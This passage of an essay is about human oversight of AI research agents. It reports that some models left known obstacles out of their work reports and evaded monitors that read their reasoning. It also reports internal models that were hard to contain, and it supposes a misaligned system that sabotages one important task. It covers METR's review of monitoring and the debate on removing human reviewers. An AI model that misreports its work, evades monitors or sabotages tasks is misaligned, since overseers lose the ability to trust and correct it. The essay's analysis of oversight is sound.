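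The freelancers were not specialists, and the models were far weaker than today's. A lawyer would have caught more of the errors in law. But better models put specialists in a similar position, as when Alpöge published a proof that used mathematics he had not mastered. He could check the proof with Lean, though, while the freelancers had only a search engine to check answers.

### Keeping people in charge, or relying on them less

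A reviewer's ignorance matters because AI systems make mistakes, and it matters even more if a system pursues aims that its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, examined this risk in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training.

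METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The low risk estimate is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but much less so about their successors, because greater ability removes the main reason for it.

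In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, the companies had found these models hard to contain or control. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. The employees' fears don't show how large the risk is, but these employees have seen models that outsiders can't test.

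Some people conclude that humans must stay in charge because the systems may be untrustworthy. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that people still set its research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. People can pause a system without understanding every line an agent writes. After a security incident in the summer, OpenAI paused some of its training work while it strengthened testing and monitoring.

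Oversight is difficult because people in charge often depend on the system's own account of its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A manager who read only such a report would approve the work without learning of the obstacles. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

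Others conclude that people who can't judge the work should stop deciding whether it passes. Karpathy spent months tuning a training setup by hand, then let an agent run overnight, and it found improvements he had overlooked. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he advises researchers to remove themselves from the loop where they have an objective measure of success, and he expects less progress in areas that are harder to measure. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects people and AI together to do best for a time, but AI alone to become more efficient eventually, "as with chess" (quoted in Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*).

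In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, accepting every answer would have scored higher than having a person review them, which seems to support removing the reviewer. But the researchers knew the model was right 75% of the time only because they had the correct answers. A company that lets an agent do work its staff can't judge doesn't know how often the agent is right. Average accuracy would also be a poor guide to a misaligned system, which might do thousands of tasks well and sabotage an important one.

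Karpathy's advice is therefore sound for proofs and for some training experiments, where the check doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. Even there, someone has to make sure the check measures what they want. For other research, putting an unqualified person in the loop adds little protection, but removing them doesn't make the system more trustworthy. People can still limit the system's access, give the work to a weaker model they understand better, or refuse to use the result.

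METR's reasoning also counts against giving agents more freedom just because they have a good record. A good record on tasks that reviewers could judge is weak evidence of how agents will perform on tasks that reviewers can't, and a model that was safe because it was weak may need tighter limits as it improves.
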